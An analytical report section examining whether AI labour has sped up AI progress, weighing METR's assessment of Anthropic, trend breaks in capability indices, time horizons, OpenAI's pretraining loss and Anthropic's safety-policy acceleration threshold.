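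Companies also have reasons to publish low figures. Detailed evidence of what works could help competitors, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A high estimate can also bring a company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The Risk Report's "less than twice as fast" is more modest than the code figures, but that alone does not make it a safe upper limit.

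The companies' political interests may bias the figures in either direction. Both companies have called for ways to control the pace of AI development, and evidence of rapid automation strengthens that case. The same evidence also makes regulation that could slow the companies down more likely.

Each company also decides what to measure, when to publish and when to stop publishing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A company whose agents started to fail more often could switch to reporting how much code they write.

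Anthropic has proposed that the public track three things at every leading laboratory: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratory divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. OpenAI supports a legal duty for companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Outside evaluators could check a sample of the work Claude supposedly led, and apply the same definition of "led" at other laboratories.

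## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether AI labour is the cause

If AI labour adds as much to research as AI companies report, their models should now be improving faster than before. Several measures show that they are, but the speed-ups differ in size and began at different times. The cause is harder to establish, because laboratories also bought more chips, changed how they train models and finished projects that people had started years earlier.

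### How to test for a trend break

Testing whether AI progress has sped up requires a measure of capability that stays comparable over time. An analyst fits a line to the scores of older models, extends it, and checks whether newer models score further above it than the usual scatter explains. Even a doubling of the pace can go unnoticed for months. Suppose models have gained 15 points a year on some index and typically land within four points of the line. If the pace doubles, a model released two months later will be only 2.5 points above the old line, which is within the usual scatter. After a year the gap will be 15 points, which is too large for scatter to explain.

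An analyst who tries every break date and keeps the best fit will also sometimes find a change of slope in pure noise. A combined trend can also steepen when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster (3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026), even if neither company's growth rate rises.

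Even a clear break in the trend does not show how large the progress multiplier is, because a trend test compares today's pace with the past pace, not with what today's pace would be without AI labour. For example, a company that suddenly had far more chips for experiments could double its pace even if AI labour added nothing, which would be a multiplier of 1.

### The break of 2024

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests and estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. It can therefore place a 2023 model that took easy tests on the same scale as a 2026 model that took hard ones, provided that enough models in between took both kinds. ECI points have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" only means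 twice as many points a year. A gain of ten points near the top of the scale may be a larger or smaller advance than the same gain lower down.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Shorter leads could come from faster progress or from closer competition, so how fast the best score rises is a better guide. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the best score has risen about twice as fast since mid-to-late 2024 as it did before, at a roughly constant rate in each period.

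Epoch AI looked for breaks in four measures of capability and also found a speed-up at about that time. The speed-up coincided with a large increase in companies' use of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to do more of whatever scores well. Companies also released reasoning models and used more computing power for each answer during this period.

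One of the four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its results best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the 2024 speed-up on other measures may partly reflect what companies trained their models to do.

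Coding agents were still too weak in 2024 to have caused this break. The pace of progress can evidently double without much AI labour, so a later doubling at one company is not enough to show that AI labour caused it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a single company comes from METR, which examined Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

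METR measured the pace of progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Based on all the evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but says that a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising.

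*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart, in which Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year. The data also fit well with a sudden rise when Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family to that point, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope. But if part of the gain came from moving to a larger model, the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9 times, because Anthropic would have to make another such move to repeat that part.

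Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

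Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons cover a longer period. The table gives the estimates that Understanding AI lists for some leading models, with the doubling time each pair implies.

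| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

In March 2025, METR estimated from models going back to 2019 that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It added that the pace might have risen in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, after METR updated its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

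The doubling time for horizons halved once, around the time of the 2024 break in the ECI, and then barely changed. If AI labour had doubled the pace of progress across the industry in 2026, we might expect horizons to have started doubling about every two months. The absence of such a change is evidence against a large industry-wide speed-up in 2026, but it is little evidence about Anthropic alone. OpenAI had led the field since 2024, so Anthropic could speed up for a while as it caught up, without changing the trend of the best models.

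Time horizons are also becoming a poorer measure. METR had to introduce harder tasks as models became too capable for the old ones, and estimates from different sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If a model can do a task that people cannot, there is no human completion time with which to measure the task's difficulty.

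### Pretraining loss

Companies have a measure that does not run out of hard questions, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

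In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published losses for some of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Most tokens are either easy for every model or impossible to guess, so a small average gain can reflect a much better grasp of the rest.

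*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in training compute should instead slow the decline, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

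Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

But the factor of seven depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The earlier record is therefore one drop followed by a long plateau rather than a steady trend. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and the pace of 2026 is at most about twice as fast as that.

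Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would make the plateau look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges it had only a small amount of unseen text for the test. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

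Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning supplied much of the difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the same reason for not relying on loss alone. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also falls over time.

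The four measures give these speed-ups:

| Measure | Speed-up | Start of the faster pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score of any developer | about 2× | mid-to-late 2024 | nostalgebraist |
| Time horizon of the best models | about 1.9× | around 2024 | *METR Time Horizons*; Kinniment and colleagues |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9× | October 2025 | METR |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1× | February 2026 | Cotra and Denain |

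Multiplying these figures together would be wrong, because they describe different companies and different parts of training. As nostalgebraist notes, the best models' rate of improvement has not doubled twice to reach four times the original.

### How much of the speed-up AI labour explains

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

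If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the progress multiplier from AI is about 1.7, not 2. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

More computing power is another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which leaves the chips Anthropic uses for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so it is worth the company doubling its experiment compute too. Progress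 then doubles, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and experiment compute for 45%.

If this split is applied to METR's 80%, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI labour, 36% from chips and 20% from other causes. The progress multiplier from AI labour alone would then be about 1.3. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more chips without paying more for each one. If the price of extra chips rises quickly, the company buys fewer and AI labour accounts for more of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI labour's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

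The two estimates also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI gave its researchers more to test, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up. METR's broader figure is reasonable for judging what happened, but Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, because next year's AI labour will have the same effect only if the supply of chips keeps up. Neither figure rests on a published measurement of how Anthropic's experiment compute grew. That compute was already growing fast before October 2025, so only growth beyond the earlier rate can explain an acceleration.

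Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break from trend is a delayed version of the speed-up OpenAI had in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's showed no such change at the time, but showed one of similar size in late 2025. Each company's models sped up once, and nobody credits AI labour for OpenAI's speed-up.

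This explanation does not by itself account for the eight months between Anthropic's release of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 and its break from trend. A slow build-up in the scale of training might explain the delay. METR's interviews and internal data also pointed towards AI as the cause, though outsiders cannot see most of that evidence. Still, because the two breaks are similar, the date of Anthropic's acceleration should count for less as evidence for AI labour.

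If a change of training method caused the speed-up, the slope should have risen once, whereas if AI labour is the cause, it should keep getting steeper as better models do more of the research. Nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores since the break as roughly a straight line, which favours a change of method, but a year of noisy scores could easily hide a gradual curve.

*Delayed human work.* Reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's falling loss, since the loss does not depend on it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers another explanation that does not require AI labour. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, solving its pretraining problems let the company apply the ideas its staff had accumulated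 and use chips it had been unable to use well.

The figures are consistent with this account. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in autumn 2026, so the steep part looks less remarkable once we count the flat years before it. Gw claims only that other explanations have to beat this one, not that it is proved. A plot of loss against training compute would help, as Raschka also suggests. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI just trained with more compute. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods, though the plot could not show whether people or AI found them.

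When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it similarly said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.

Better training data may explain part of the fall in OpenAI's loss, which it measures on code from its own codebase. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull decisions that can improve a model. If OpenAI raised that share, its models would predict code better without improving as much at anything else. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from this.

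Part of the apparent speed-up may come from tests that have changed or are too narrow. Companies train their models on tasks much like those in the tests, and most test tasks have checkable answers. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far it extends to real-world ability. Progress on WeirdML has been steady, so an acceleration on some tests can be missing from others. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, which could instead hide part of a real speed-up.

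AI labour also works best on tasks whose results can be checked, so it may be speeding up the parts of research that raise test scores. If so, METR would be right about the cause, but the AECI would overstate how much faster AI is improving in general. METR's pilot, in which a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast at optimising a program, supports that possibility. However, the pilot covers a single task and doesn't establish what share of Anthropic's research resembles it.

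### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has made its own judgement about the acceleration because its safety policy requires one. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if two conditions hold. First, it must observe or expect progress in its overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research, as opposed to growth in chips or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

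*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speed-up at less than twofold, but that the private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

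The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, but it determines whether a company has crossed the threshold. In its review of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might have crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

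In early November, Anthropic warned in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

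That statement is partly a forecast, so it does not independently confirm METR's estimate. The two also use different standards. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace on well-specified tasks with its average between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. A company could meet METR's standard without meeting the policy's, or could expect to meet the policy's within months. For a safety threshold, acting on that expectation makes sense, because waiting for a clear trend break could delay action by most of a year.

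### Why 45 times the code gives only about twice the pace

Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen more than 45-fold since 2024, yet METR found only about a doubling in the pace of progress. The two figures are compatible because there are several steps between writing code and improving capability, and each reduces the gain.

One limit on the gains from faster coding is the other work engineers do. METR's Thomas Kwa applies Amdahl's law to Anthropic's earlier eightfold figure. If coding had been half the work and the rest were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. It rose far more than that, so either engineers can partly replace other work with code or much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa thinks researchers have plausibly gained a good deal, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

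The table shows the steps from the 45-fold increase to the overall pace. Only the first figure is a measurement, and the others follow from assumptions that seem reasonable but that nobody has tested at Anthropic.

| Step | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Anthropic's reported figure | 45× |
| Useful code | The average line is worth a fifth as much as before | 9× |
| Output per researcher | Coding was half the work, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 | 3× |
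| Pace of software progress | Labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and experiment compute is unchanged | 1.8× |
| Overall pace of AI progress | Software supplied half of past progress and larger training runs the other half | 1.4× |

In the third step, a ninefold gain in half of the work multiplies the whole by three, the square root of nine. In the last step, software improves 1.8 times as fast while training compute grows as before, so overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, the average of 1.8 and 1. Duplicated effort between agents would lower this figure further. It would be 1.9 if every line of the new code were as valuable as the old, and at most about 1.2 if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions.

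These results are close to the multipliers of 1.3 and 1.7 that follow from Tadepalli's and METR's estimates. We should therefore expect an enormous rise in code even if the multiplier is modest. Under the table's assumptions, a further doubling of code would raise the overall pace only from 1.4 to about 1.6.

The two figures also cover different periods. The 45-fold figure is for July to September 2026, while METR's estimate covers models from October 2025 onwards. Anthropic developed most of those models when its engineers were producing much less code. Any effect of the summer's code on capability would appear mainly in models that Anthropic had not finished when METR's team left in October.
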